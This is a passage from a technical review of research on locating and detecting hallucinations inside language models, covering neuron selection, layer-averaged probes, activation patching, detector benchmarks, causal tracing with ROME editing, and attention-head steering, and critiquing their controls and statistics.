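The comparison with random neurons looks better mainly because switching off random neurons did so much harm. It is hard to see why removing at most a few hundred random neurons out of nearly 1.8 million should lower title accuracy by 16 points. The team's test of this comparison gave p = 0.062, the lowest value possible with one field tied and only four left.

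Multiplying the activations by 4 had a more consistent effect, lowering accuracy in all five targeted fields. But the random control only covers switching neurons off. Amplifying the title neurons also reduced author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%, so it may have disrupted the model generally instead of strengthening a specific tendency to invent titles.

### Selected neurons and random ones

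Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, tested whether neurons can predict a hallucination before the answer begins. They read activations at the last token of the prompt in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. To score each neuron without regression, they subtracted the input to its gate (the entry of W_gate · x before φ) from its activation, averaged the result separately for hallucinated and truthful answers, and multiplied the difference between the averages by |w_j|. They ranked the neurons on one set of facts, then used the top-ranked ones to train classifiers on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA.

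Most of the top-ranked neurons lie in the upper layers. Yet in five of six combinations of model and dataset, the team got a better best result using only neurons from the lower half or lower three quarters of the layers than using all layers. Detection therefore doesn't require the upper layers. Their neurons may rank highly partly because the score doesn't divide by a neuron's normal variation. If activations are larger in the upper layers, differences between averages will tend to be larger there too.

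The selected neurons did no better than random neurons when the classifier received as many neurons as the hidden state has entries (4,096 in Llama). On the facts used for selection, the selected neurons had AUROCs of 0.825, 0.738 and 0.753, while random neurons had 0.829, 0.753 and 0.768. Selection helped only when the classifier received very few neurons. On TriviaQA, the top-ranked sets of 4 to 256 neurons always beat the average of random sets from the same layers, but the advantage shrank as the sets grew. On TruthfulQA, selection didn't help Qwen at any set size.

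These results fit the correlations that Cavus and colleagues found. A small set of well-chosen neurons can be an efficient detector, even though thousands of others contain the same information. Derogar Odolou and colleagues did not alter any neurons, so their results can't show which neurons cause errors.

### Averaging over every layer

If the signal is so widely distributed, a detector may do best by using every layer. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, train probes on the attention heads at the last token of the prompt and keep the best head in each layer. Each probe produces a score L(ℓ), its estimate of the log-odds that the statement or the coming answer is false. The detector then takes the plain average over all m layers:

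L = (1/m) Σ L(ℓ)

It had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 24 combinations of six models and four benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks supply statements for the models to read, and only TruthfulQA uses answers the models wrote.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether to weight some layers more than others by comparing a plain average with one weighted by linear discriminant analysis. The plain average kept at least 91.7% of the weighted average's signal-to-noise ratio, and its AUROC was at most 0.0072 lower. In Lee and colleagues' tests of LayerMix, by contrast, averaging over all layers did slightly worse than using the best single layer. Their probes use the whole hidden state, whereas HalluTracer uses one attention head per layer. The signal from a single head is probably noisier and so benefits more from averaging.

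Averaging can help even if every layer carries the same information. Suppose false answers score higher than true ones by the same amount d in each layer, the scores vary with variance s², and any two layers have a correlation of r. The average over m layers still has the difference d, but its variance is

s² · [1 + (m − 1) r] / m

With 32 layers and r = 0.8, this is 0.81 s², so the signal-to-noise ratio rises by about 11%, entirely because noise falls. HalluTracer's results show that truthfulness can be read at many depths, but they don't show that many layers contribute to the error, since one layer's output can stay in the residual stream.

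### Swapping states between true and false runs

A causal experiment in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) seems to support the view that no layer is the origin of hallucinations. It uses Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 28 layers, and 61 prompts, such as "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe,". Akarlar sampled 20 completions of each prompt, and 27 of the prompts produced at least two correct and two hallucinated completions. Because the completions being compared share a prompt, any difference between them comes from the tokens the model happened to sample.

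The hidden states of correct and hallucinated runs are identical before the first generated token. In 23 of 25 prompts, the predictions diverge clearly as soon as that token differs. Akarlar then used activation patching, which meant replacing the hidden state at one layer of a correct run with the state from a hallucinated run, or the reverse, just after the first token and letting the model continue. Each layer had 24 trials, three for each of eight prompts.

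| | Lowest layer rate | Average over layers | Highest layer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False state placed in a correct run, answer becomes false | 54.2% | 68.5% | 87.5% (layer 20) |
| Correct state placed in a false run, answer becomes correct | not given | 16.0% | 33.3% (layer 24) |

Akarlar interprets hallucination as a stable state that is easy for a model to enter and hard to leave. On this view, hallucination does not originate in any single layer, because a false state corrupts the answer at every depth.

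The differences between layers are no larger than chance would produce. If every layer had a true corruption rate of 68.5%, the rates measured from 24 independent trials per layer would have a standard deviation of 9.5 points. The observed standard deviation is 9.1. For repairs, the expected standard deviation is 7.5 points and the observed one is 6.5. If the true repair rate were 16% in every layer, at least one of the 28 layers would still reach 33.3% more than half the time. The experiment therefore gives no reason to single out layer 20 or layer 24.

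The method should produce a flat profile no matter where the error began. The two runs differ in their first token, and the hidden state carries information about that token through all the layers. Replacing the state at any layer therefore gives the layers above it information about a different first token. This can change the rest of the answer even if no layer malfunctioned.

The imbalance between corruption and repair also has a more ordinary explanation. When Akarlar sampled these prompts again without patching, only 10.4% of the answers were correct, so a disturbance that makes the model start over would corrupt most correct runs and repair few false ones. Akarlar compares the lowest corruption rate, 54.2%, with the 10.4% baseline, but that baseline is a rate of correct answers, so it is only relevant to repairs.

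A suitable control would insert a state from an unrelated prompt, or from another correct run, into a correct run and count how often the answer becomes false. Akarlar's table of controls covers only repairs. Correct states from a different prompt repaired the answer in 12.5% of trials, compared with 33.3% for states from the same prompt (p = 0.056).

Akarlar also reports that repair requires a sustained intervention, because the success rate at layer 20 rose from 12.5% when patching one step to 33.3% when patching four. But elsewhere the paper gives 29.2% and 33.3% for patching one step at the same layer. The three one-step rates correspond to three, seven and eight successes in 24 trials, and any benefit of longer patching depends on which is right.

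### What training rewards

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucination to how developers train and grade models, without reference to any layer. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining, so it should always guess. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Gao and colleagues apply similar reasoning to pre-training, which rewards a model for predicting the next token of a text whether or not the text is true.

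On this account, a layer or neuron is at most where a model carries out a behavior it learned in training. That behavior could depend on a few neurons or on all the layers, because training changes whichever weights improve the score, so the theory is compatible with both views. It doesn't explain why a trained model declines one question and invents an answer to the next. The weights are the same in both cases, so the difference has to come from how the model processes the two prompts.

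## Whether the signals track falsehood, failed recall or the test set

Probes, activation statistics and selected neurons can all distinguish many hallucinations from correct answers, but they may be responding to something other than falsehood. Models make more mistakes about obscure subjects, so a detector could succeed just by detecting that a subject is obscure. If the model did not write the false answers itself, the detector could succeed by detecting how they are worded. The layer where it works best would then be the layer where obscurity or wording is easiest to detect, which may not be where errors begin.

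### Errors that look like recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, true or not. Their example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. The same association can lead a model to a true statement about him and to the false one that he was born there. (The paper's example of the true statement is that he studied in Chicago. In fact he taught there.)

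The team gave 12,293 prompts to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each asking for the father, mother, spouse or date of birth of a person in the Wikidata database. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention to the subject's tokens and used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far the model's next-token probabilities shifted. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if its shift exceeded the average for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise.

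| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

By this rule, only 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's depend on the subject as much as a typical correct answer does. Associated hallucinations resemble Yu and colleagues' extraction errors, but Yu's team sorted errors by whether the right answer was present inside the model, so the two studies' shares aren't comparable.

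Cheang and colleagues then made three interventions: corrupting the subject's vectors, blocking attention from the last token to the subject five layers at a time, and corrupting the last token's vector. For correct answers, the effects followed Geva and colleagues' sequence. The subject's vectors mattered in early layers, attention in middle layers and the last token in upper layers. Associated hallucinations showed nearly the same pattern. All three interventions changed the output much less for unassociated hallucinations.

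The two kinds of error also differ in the size (norm) of the subject's vectors. The first version of *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Llama the average norm for associated hallucinations is 0.99 times that for correct answers. For unassociated hallucinations, it reports a ratio of 0.96 at the first layer, and the revised version reports about 0.95 in layers 10 to 15. These differences are small. Recall can't explain much of the difference at the first layer, because the model has barely begun to process the name. Spelling may explain part of it, since obscure names are more likely to contain rare tokens.

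The contrast is clearer between obscure and popular people. The team used monthly Wikipedia page views to estimate how often each person appears in the training text. For the least viewed people, 5% of Llama's answers were correct, 94% were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. For the most viewed people, 52% were correct, 34% were unassociated hallucinations and 14% were associated ones. Associated hallucinations therefore make up about 1% of the errors about the least viewed people and 29% of those about the most viewed.

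The next table shows how well several signals separate each kind of error from correct answers in Llama. The team trained each probe on 2,000 examples, tested it on 400, and averaged the AUROC over five random splits.

| Signal | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's vector | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
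| Probe on the last token's vector, final layer | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views alone detect unassociated hallucinations nearly as well as the best probe, without any access to the model. On associated hallucinations, page views and answer probability are useless and the probes are weak. Mistral's last-token probe shows the same contrast, with 0.63 and 0.92. (For two other signals, the paper's tables disagree: one credits 0.57 and 0.81 to Mistral's subject vector, and another credits them to page views.)

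A single score for all errors hides this weakness. The AUROC for a mixed group of errors is the average of the AUROCs for each type, weighted by the number of errors of that type. A detector that scored 0.69 on associated hallucinations and 0.93 on unassociated ones would therefore score 0.89 on all of Llama's errors.

The same overlap limited an attempt to train a model to refuse questions. After Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused only 28% of questions that had produced associated hallucinations, slightly less than the 29.5% it refused among questions it had answered correctly. When they trained it on associated hallucinations instead, it still refused only 33% of questions of that kind.

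### How much the labelling rule builds in

Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that the attention result follows from how they sorted the errors, since they selected associated hallucinations for their strong reaction to blocked attention. Of the other two interventions, only the one on the last token is a reasonably separate test, although the team regards both as independent confirmation. The other intervention corrupts the subject's vectors. All four prompt templates end with "is", after the subject's name, so information at the subject's tokens can reach the prediction only through attention. If blocking that route changes the answer a lot, corrupting the subject's vectors will usually do so too.

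The rule also splits only the wrong answers by how much they depend on the subject. Every associated hallucination therefore depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does, while correct answers fall on both sides of that average. Suppose half of the correct answers lie above the average and are distributed the same way as the associated hallucinations. A detector that measured only dependence on the subject, and flagged high values, would then rank an associated hallucination above every correct answer in the lower half and, on average, above half of those in the upper half. Its AUROC would be 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, even though it had no information about truth. A detector that flagged low values would get about 0.75 on unassociated hallucinations for the same reason.

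Part of the probe's score of 0.69 on associated hallucinations may come from the sorting rule instead of from any sign of falsehood. The rule's actual contribution could be much smaller than 0.25, because the probe on attention weights scored only 0.58, and one might expect that probe to measure dependence on the subject best.

The low scores are not circular, though. If the last token's final vector contained a strong linear signal of falsehood, a probe trained on correct answers and associated hallucinations would find it however the team had sorted the errors. The sorting can only have helped the probe, by adding another difference between the two groups. The detection experiment therefore supports the recall account better than the patching does. Comparing associated hallucinations only with correct answers that depend equally on the subject would remove this added difference.

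### The case for a truth signal

The first version of the paper concluded that models do not encode truthfulness in their hidden states at all. The revision says that these states "mainly" reflect recall, which fits the data better because the last-token probe's 95% interval for associated hallucinations in Llama is 0.66 to 0.72, well above chance. Part of that margin could come from the labelling.

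Someone who thinks models represent truth could also object that Cheang and colleagues probed the wrong layer and token. Their last-token probe reads only the final layer, apparently at the end of the prompt, whereas Orgad and colleagues got their best results at the exact answer token, often in middle to later layers. Cheang and colleagues may therefore have underestimated what a probe can detect, though it is still unclear whether probing at the better position would help with associated hallucinations in particular.

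Orgad and colleagues' experiment with 30 sampled answers per question provides a better reply. All 30 answers concern the same subject, so a probe that picks out the right one can't be relying on how familiar the subject is. The probe might still pick whichever answer the model associates most strongly with the subject. But it also raised accuracy on questions the model usually answered wrongly, where the strongest association is presumably with the wrong answer, so pure recall doesn't easily explain the result.

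The same study also partly supports the recall account. Its probes scored only 0.59 to 0.67 at recognising questions on which the model kept repeating the same mistake. Such mistakes are probably often associated ones, and the scores are close to the 0.63 and 0.69 that Cheang and colleagues found. Hidden states may well contain some information about truth beyond recall, but it is much weaker than the signal that a model lacks knowledge of the subject.

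A probe's best layer in a free-generation test may therefore be the best layer for detecting unfamiliar subjects. Cheang and colleagues measured how similar the last token's vectors are to one another within each group. In Llama's early layers, the average cosine similarity is about 0.9 in all three groups. By layer 25 of 32, it has fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated hallucinations, but only to 0.5 for unassociated hallucinations. It falls further in the first two groups because information about each subject has made their vectors diverge. Unassociated hallucinations begin to stand out in the middle layers, where attention brings the subject's information to the end of the prompt. A probe could peak there simply because that information has arrived.

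Supplied-answer tests largely avoid this problem because they usually pair a right and a wrong answer to the same question. But someone has to write the wrong answers, and the way they are written can reveal that they are wrong.

### A large comparison of detectors

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, argue that much of the reported progress in detecting hallucinations comes from the test sets. They compared 22 methods on six datasets, using Llama-3.3-70B as the main model and running a few of the methods on 11 other models. They classify HaluEval, TruthfulQA, the medical set MedHallu and a set of legal questions as supplied-answer tests. The two datasets they classify as free generation are RAGTruth, where answers should follow from retrieved documents, and HaluBench, which covers questions from several fields.

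Their own detector is also called DRIFT, but it works differently from Bhatnagar and colleagues' detector. Theirs is an inter-layer probe that takes hidden states at relative depths of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85 and averages each over the answer's tokens. For each of the six pairs of layers, it records the difference between the two averaged vectors, the size of that difference and the cosine between the vectors. In Llama-3.3-70B, whose hidden states have 8,192 entries, this gives 6 × 8,194 = 49,164 numbers, which go into a logistic regression.

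The next table gives AUROCs for some of the methods on Llama-3.3-70B. The version of SAPLMA here is a logistic regression on one layer, not Azaria and Mitchell's neural network. Activation variance measures how much hidden states vary over ten sampled completions. PRISM prompts the model to consider whether a statement is true, then reads a hidden state. The token-probability classifier uses only statistics such as the mean and minimum probability, not hidden states.

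| Method | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | not given | 0.77 |
| Inter-layer probe | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| PRISM | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
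| Token probabilities | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that wording explains the high scores on supplied answers. They also conclude that supervised probes on upper layers detect real hallucinations on HaluBench, but that no method works on RAGTruth. On HaluBench, the inter-layer probe and SAPLMA both average 0.879 over the 12 models. The differences between layers seem to add nothing, because a probe that just joins the hidden states of three layers averages 0.883.

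### Problems with the text-only baseline

The baseline is central to the argument, but its published formula can't produce the published scores. For a judged answer r, it is

s(r) = cos( tfidf(r_hal), tfidf(r_ref) )

where r_hal is the hallucinated answer, r_ref is the reference answer, and tfidf turns a text into a list of word counts in which rarer words weigh more. The formula compares the two answers of a pair with each other, so it gives both the same score.

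Suppose both answers in one pair score 0.4 and both answers in another score 0.7. The wrong answer from the second pair scores higher than the right answer from the first, but the right answer from the second also scores higher than the wrong answer from the first. These results cancel, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5, however many pairs there are. The 0.98 on HaluEval must come from a different calculation. If that calculation compares each answer with the reference, it uses the answer key, and a high score wouldn't show that the false answers can be identified from their wording alone.

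The paper also says that the text-only score explains 81% of the variation in the methods' AUROCs on the four supplied datasets. But each dataset has only one text-only score, so it can't explain why the methods' AUROCs range from 0.43 to 1.00 on HaluEval alone. Fifteen of the 22 methods have an AUROC of 0.58 or less there, so HaluEval doesn't inflate every detector's results.

SAPLMA's 0.54 on HaluEval is particularly odd. Lee and colleagues' version reached 0.930 on the dialogue part of the same benchmark, and Aiersilan's linear probes were nearly perfect on HaluEval. If the wording is so revealing, a trained probe should have scored well here too.

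The claim about HaluEval may still be right. Aiersilan's simple statistic of first-layer attention also did well on it, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu's token-probability classifier scored 0.87 without hidden states. Length isn't the main clue, at least in the dialogue part, where Lee and colleagues scored only 0.610 using the answer's word count. The same measure scored 0.546 on TruthfulQA and 0.511 on FaithDial, and correcting for length changed their probe's AUROC by at most 0.003. But false answers can still differ from true ones in vocabulary or style.

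The baseline also casts doubt on the paper's favourable result. The results table gives the baseline a score of 0.77 on HaluBench, but a figure shows about 0.50. If the table is right, HaluBench has stronger text cues than MedHallu or TruthfulQA, which the paper treats as affected by such cues. On TruthfulQA, the inter-layer probe scores only 0.04 above the baseline, less than the 0.05 the paper requires before it accepts that a signal reflects more than the text.

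The claim about RAGTruth also has exceptions. According to the text, all methods score between 0.43 and 0.57, but the table lists PRISM at 0.39 and activation variance at 0.78. A method with no signal would have a standard error of about 0.06 if the score covers only the fifth of the 500 answers that was reportedly held out, and about 0.03 if it covers them all. The 0.78 is far above chance in both cases, so it is either a mistake or the best result on a benchmark the paper calls unsolved.

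A layer comparison in the paper shows why a sound baseline matters. The table gives the AUROC of probes on single layers of the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B.

| Layer | Relative depth | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.611 | 0.741 |
| 32 | 0.40 | 0.643 | 0.793 |
| 48 | 0.60 | 0.694 | 0.862 |
| 56 | 0.70 | 0.709 | 0.882 |
| 64 | 0.80 | 0.718 | 0.895 |
| 68 | 0.85 | 0.711 | 0.898 |

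Scores rise until at least 80% of the way through the model, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that the signal is concentrated in the upper layers. But the text-only score on TruthfulQA is 0.69, which is higher than the scores for the first two layers in the table and at most 0.03 below the rest. If that score is taken at face value, the wording alone could account for nearly all of the curve.

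### Who wrote the answers

The labelled answers supplied with HaluBench and RAGTruth, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe as free-generation tests, can't have been written by the models they studied. Both datasets date from 2024, while Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Phi-4-mini appeared in 2025. Llama-3.3-70B, used for the RAGTruth results, came out months after that dataset.

The models almost certainly read answers that other systems or people had written. New answers would have needed new labels, and the paper reports only the labels that came with the datasets. According to the paper, one of its methods also requires a supplied answer, and that method has a score of 0.97 on HaluBench. The 0.91 on HaluBench therefore shows that a probe can help a model judge someone else's answer as it reads it. That may be useful for checking text, but it doesn't show that the probe would catch the model's own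 errors.

Only one of the paper's experiments changes who writes the answers. When the researchers repeated the HaluEval test with freely generated responses, the inter-layer probe's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. This supports their main argument better than the text-only baseline does, though the researchers don't explain how they labelled the new responses. In Lee and colleagues' small pilot on Qwen2.5-7B, the supplied-answer direction fell all the way to chance on the model's own answers.

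Conversely, detectors designed for generated text can do badly on supplied answers. The ICR Probe scored 0.800 for Qwen2.5-7B in Zhang and colleagues' HaluEval test, but averaged only 0.628 over the three models that Lee and colleagues tested on HaluEval's dialogues. Lee and colleagues note that their setup tests such methods outside the conditions they were designed for. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* similarly cautions that the synthetic statements used in earlier studies of truthfulness may be a poor guide to what a model writes itself.

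The gap may arise partly because a model assigns high probability to all of its own answers. Supplied answers can be unlikely for reasons unrelated to truth, such as an unusual phrase or an abrupt change of style, and a probe can learn to detect these. Average token probability doesn't capture the difference, since it scored only 0.49 on HaluEval. The token-probability classifier scored higher, which suggests that the difference appears in how the probabilities vary within the answer.

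### Controls for a claim about a layer

A layer study needs to show that its probe has not memorised the examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a random label and kept it the same throughout the training and test data. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which label each word has. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

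For hallucinations, the equivalent would be to give each person or fact a random label and use the same people or facts in training and testing. Suppose a probe scores 0.90 at layer 15 and 0.85 at layer 5 on the real labels, but 0.80 and 0.60 on the random ones. Layer 5 has the higher selectivity despite its lower score on the real labels, and most of layer 15's success could come from recognising individual subjects.

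Shuffling the labels of single examples is a weaker test. Lee and colleagues got 0.500 with random labels, which guards against some programming errors and leaks. Hussain and Kantarcioglu shuffled only the test labels, after training the probe. Any detector then has an average AUROC of 0.5, even one that relies entirely on wording or memorisation, so this check can't reveal either problem.

A text-only baseline should judge one answer at a time, without access to the reference answer. A simple classifier could do this, trained on the words and length of the answers and tested on new questions, with the same split as the probes. A layer's curve is interesting where it rises above this baseline. Even then, a probe might be using subtler features of the text that the classifier misses.

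Researchers can keep a probe's weights fixed to test whether its signal carries over to an unseen dataset. They can also train a new probe at the same layer to test whether that layer is still useful. The second test is easier to pass because one layer can contain a different useful direction for each dataset, as Lee and colleagues found.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran the first test with their inter-layer probe on all 30 pairs of different datasets, and the AUROC averaged 0.504. They cite the best result, 0.725 from HaluEval to HaluBench, to support their claim that probes transfer well within the same kind of dataset, but they classify one of these datasets as supplied answers and the other as free generation. The transfer would be less surprising if both consist of supplied answers. Some scores fall well below chance, such as 0.307 from RAGTruth to HaluBench. Orgad and colleagues reversed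 such scores, which would turn this one into 0.693, but a user of the detector wouldn't know in advance to reverse it.

The most relevant test uses answers that the model wrote itself. Sampling right and wrong answers to the same question would also hold the subject's popularity constant, and their style should differ less because one model writes both. But this sampling works only for questions that the model sometimes gets right. It leaves out questions on which the model always gives the same wrong answer, the kind of error that probes detect worst.

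## Whether locating a layer shows where to correct the error

Many papers use a probe or a patching experiment to identify a layer, change that layer, and conclude from the drop in errors that the errors came from there. Yu and colleagues' two-stage fine-tuning, DeLask's damping of late layers and the scaling of H-neurons all rely on some version of this argument. It holds only if the same change would help less elsewhere. In direct tests so far, changing the identified place has often worked little or no better than changing other places.

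### Tracing a fact and overwriting it

The best-known test concerns stored facts, not hallucinations. In 2022 Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a method for finding where a model stores a fact, and ROME, a method for overwriting it. They used the tracing results to choose which layer to edit with ROME.

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching. The experimenter adds random noise to the input vectors of the prompt's subject so that the model no longer predicts the correct answer, then restores the original vector at one token and layer and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. For a prompt about which city the Space Needle is in, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 without noise and 0.001 with it. If restoring one vector raised the probability to 0.5, the tracing effect would be (0.5 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001), or 54%. Researchers usually restore several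 neighbouring layers at once.

ROME changes the matrix W_down in a single feed-forward sublayer. Let k be the neuron activations at the last token of the subject, so that the sublayer's output there is W_down · k. ROME searches for an output v* that would make the model give the new answer, then alters the matrix so that k produces it. In its simplest form, the change is

W_new = W_down + (v* − W_down · k) kᵀ / (k · k)

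Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v*. For another subject with activations k′, the output changes by (v* − W_down · k)(k · k′)/(k · k), which is small if the two subjects activate different neurons. ROME also uses statistics about many other subjects to limit these changes.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing a particular fact predicts where ROME can overwrite it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and used ROME to replace each with a false one, in nine different layers. Their rewrite score is the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that the edit achieves:

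(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method usually edit. Some appeared to be in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20, but ROME still overwrote them. At layer 6, its default for GPT-J, the average rewrite score was 99%, and the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. The correlation was close to zero in most other layers.

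The team also found that the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, the tracing effect explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. Tracing therefore adds 0.1 percentage points once the layer is known.

These figures make the result look clearer than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance that the layer explains probably comes from the last layer's failure. When nearly every edit succeeds, little variance is left for tracing to explain. But the team repeated the analysis with other editing methods and goals, where the layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average. Tracing could have explained much more there, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points.

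Some of these goals should have favoured tracing. One was to erase the stored fact, and another was to strengthen it. The goal most like tracing, and closest to correcting a failure of recall, was to make the model give the right answer while the subject stayed noisy. Tracing predicted success best for this goal when the team edited by fine-tuning, but it added only about 3 points.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where the model's hidden states carry a fact, whereas editing shows where an intervention can change the model's output. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and some happen to do so, so an edit in one layer can override information built up in others. They find this puzzling because reordering a transformer's layers badly damages the model, which suggests that it should matter where information enters the residual stream.

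The experiments don't test natural hallucinations. GPT-J completed all 652 facts correctly before editing, and most of the edits made its answers worse. Still, the results undermine the inference that an error originates in the layer where a correction works, because ROME succeeded in layers where tracing found little sign of the fact.

### Agreement in one model and not in another

A study of masked diffusion models shows that tracing and editing sometimes do point to the same layers. These models start with a row of blank positions and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides, instead of writing from left to right. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) edited 500 facts at a time in two such models, LLaDA and Dream. They used MEMIT, which spreads a ROME-like change over several layers, and varied which four consecutive layers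 they edited.

They compared the results with causal tracing and two other ways of locating facts: attribution, which estimates each sublayer's influence from gradients, and knockout, which sets the feed-forward outputs to zero. The table gives rank correlations across layers, where 1 means two methods put the layers in the same order.

| Comparison | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing and attribution | 0.90 | 0.98 |
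| Tracing and knockout | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Tracing and editing success | 0.98 | 0.33 |

In Dream, the three methods of locating facts agree closely with one another, so a faulty tracing experiment probably doesn't explain the low correlation with editing. All three show the effect fading after the early-to-middle layers, while editing works across a much broader range of layers.

The rank correlation of 0.98 for LLaDA is weaker evidence for tracing than it seems, because any two curves that mostly fall with depth have a high rank correlation. The two curves are also averages over different sets of facts, so their similarity doesn't show whether tracing one fact reveals where to edit that fact, which is the question Hase and colleagues asked. Park and Jo don't rely on tracing to choose layers. They try each window and keep the one that works best.

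They also found that the token where tracing has its largest effect is not always the best one to edit. In DiffuGPT-m, a small diffusion model, that effect is largest at the first token of the subject, but editing there succeeds 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last token.

Nor does a failed edit show that the layer was wrong. In LLaDA, edits succeeded for 92% of new answers that were one token long but only 27% of those that were four tokens long. Park and Jo traced this to how they had computed the edit, which assumed that every position in the answer was still blank. When they also included partly filled answers, success on four-token answers rose to 73% with the same layers edited. (The new procedure ran for longer, but extra time alone raised success only to 39%.)

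### Steering attention heads

Steering, unlike editing, does not change a model's weights. Li, Patel and colleagues (*Inference-Time Intervention*, 2023) used it to make models more truthful. They trained a linear probe on each of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 attention heads to tell true answers from false ones in TruthfulQA. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best, on a head in layer 14, reached 83.3% accuracy on held-out examples.

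The method then shifts the output of the heads with the most accurate probes. If o_h is the output of head h and Q_h is the matrix that writes it into the residual stream, the attention sublayer's output becomes

a(ℓ) = Σ Q_h (o_h + α σ_h θ_h)

The direction θ_h points from the head's average output for false answers towards its average for true ones. The number σ_h is the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction, and α sets the strength of the shift. For heads outside the chosen group, θ_h is zero. The model applies the shift for every token it generates.

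The shift raised the share of truthful answers from Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Li, Patel and colleagues do not claim to understand what the shift does inside the model, and the improvement alone does not show that the model represents truth in the chosen heads. They also chose the number of heads and the strength of the shift by trying many values.

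Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, repeated the experiment on Alpaca with a control. They compared the 16 heads with the best probes with 16 random sets of 16 heads. Applying the original shift to the heads with the best probes gave a much better combined score for truthful and informative answers than applying it to random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which often had no noticeable effect.

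This comparison is weaker evidence that the probed heads are special than it looks, because the same activations determine both which heads to shift and in which direction. Where a probe fails, the average outputs for true and false answers may barely differ, which would make the estimated direction mostly noise. A random head may therefore do badly because the experimenter shifted it in a useless direction.

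Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best shift they could find for each set of heads. If o is the combined output of all heads in a layer and W is the matrix that writes it into the residual stream, the trained shift adds

(u · o) W b

to the layer's output. The vector u sets the strength for each token, and b has nonzero entries only for the chosen heads. Training adjusts both so that truthful answers become more probable relative to false ones.

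With trained shifts, random sets of heads often did as well as the probed set, and both came close to the result of training the attention output matrices throughout the model. The pair then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five worked about as well as the full training, although none had an accurate probe. At that rate, about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would work as well, but with only 24 tried, the true number could be below 100 or above 400.

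In the single-head experiment, only b is limited to the chosen head. Under the published formula, the strength of the correction can depend, through u, on the output of all 32 heads in the layer. The experiment therefore shows that a random head is a good enough place to apply a correction, but it doesn't show that one head contains all the information the correction needs.

A defender of the probed heads could also reply that training can build a new behaviour almost anywhere, whereas the original shift uses a difference that already exists in the model. The probed heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which measure the probability of fixed answers rather than what the model writes. Wang and Veitch acknowledge that these heads may matter for what the model "knows", but they don't regard the advantage as rigorous evidence. Their experiment covers only one model and one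 benchmark. Even so, it means that the improvement in Alpaca's answers no longer supports singling out a particular set of heads.

### Later layers compensate

Ablation removes something instead of adding it, but this doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, because the outputs of other layers can change in response. The answer may hardly change without a layer even if that layer mattered.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this response in a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. They compared a layer's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the top answer's logit, with its total effect, which is how far that logit falls when the layer is removed. For most prompts and layers the total effect was smaller, although one would expect it to be at least as large because removing a layer also deprives later layers of its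 output.

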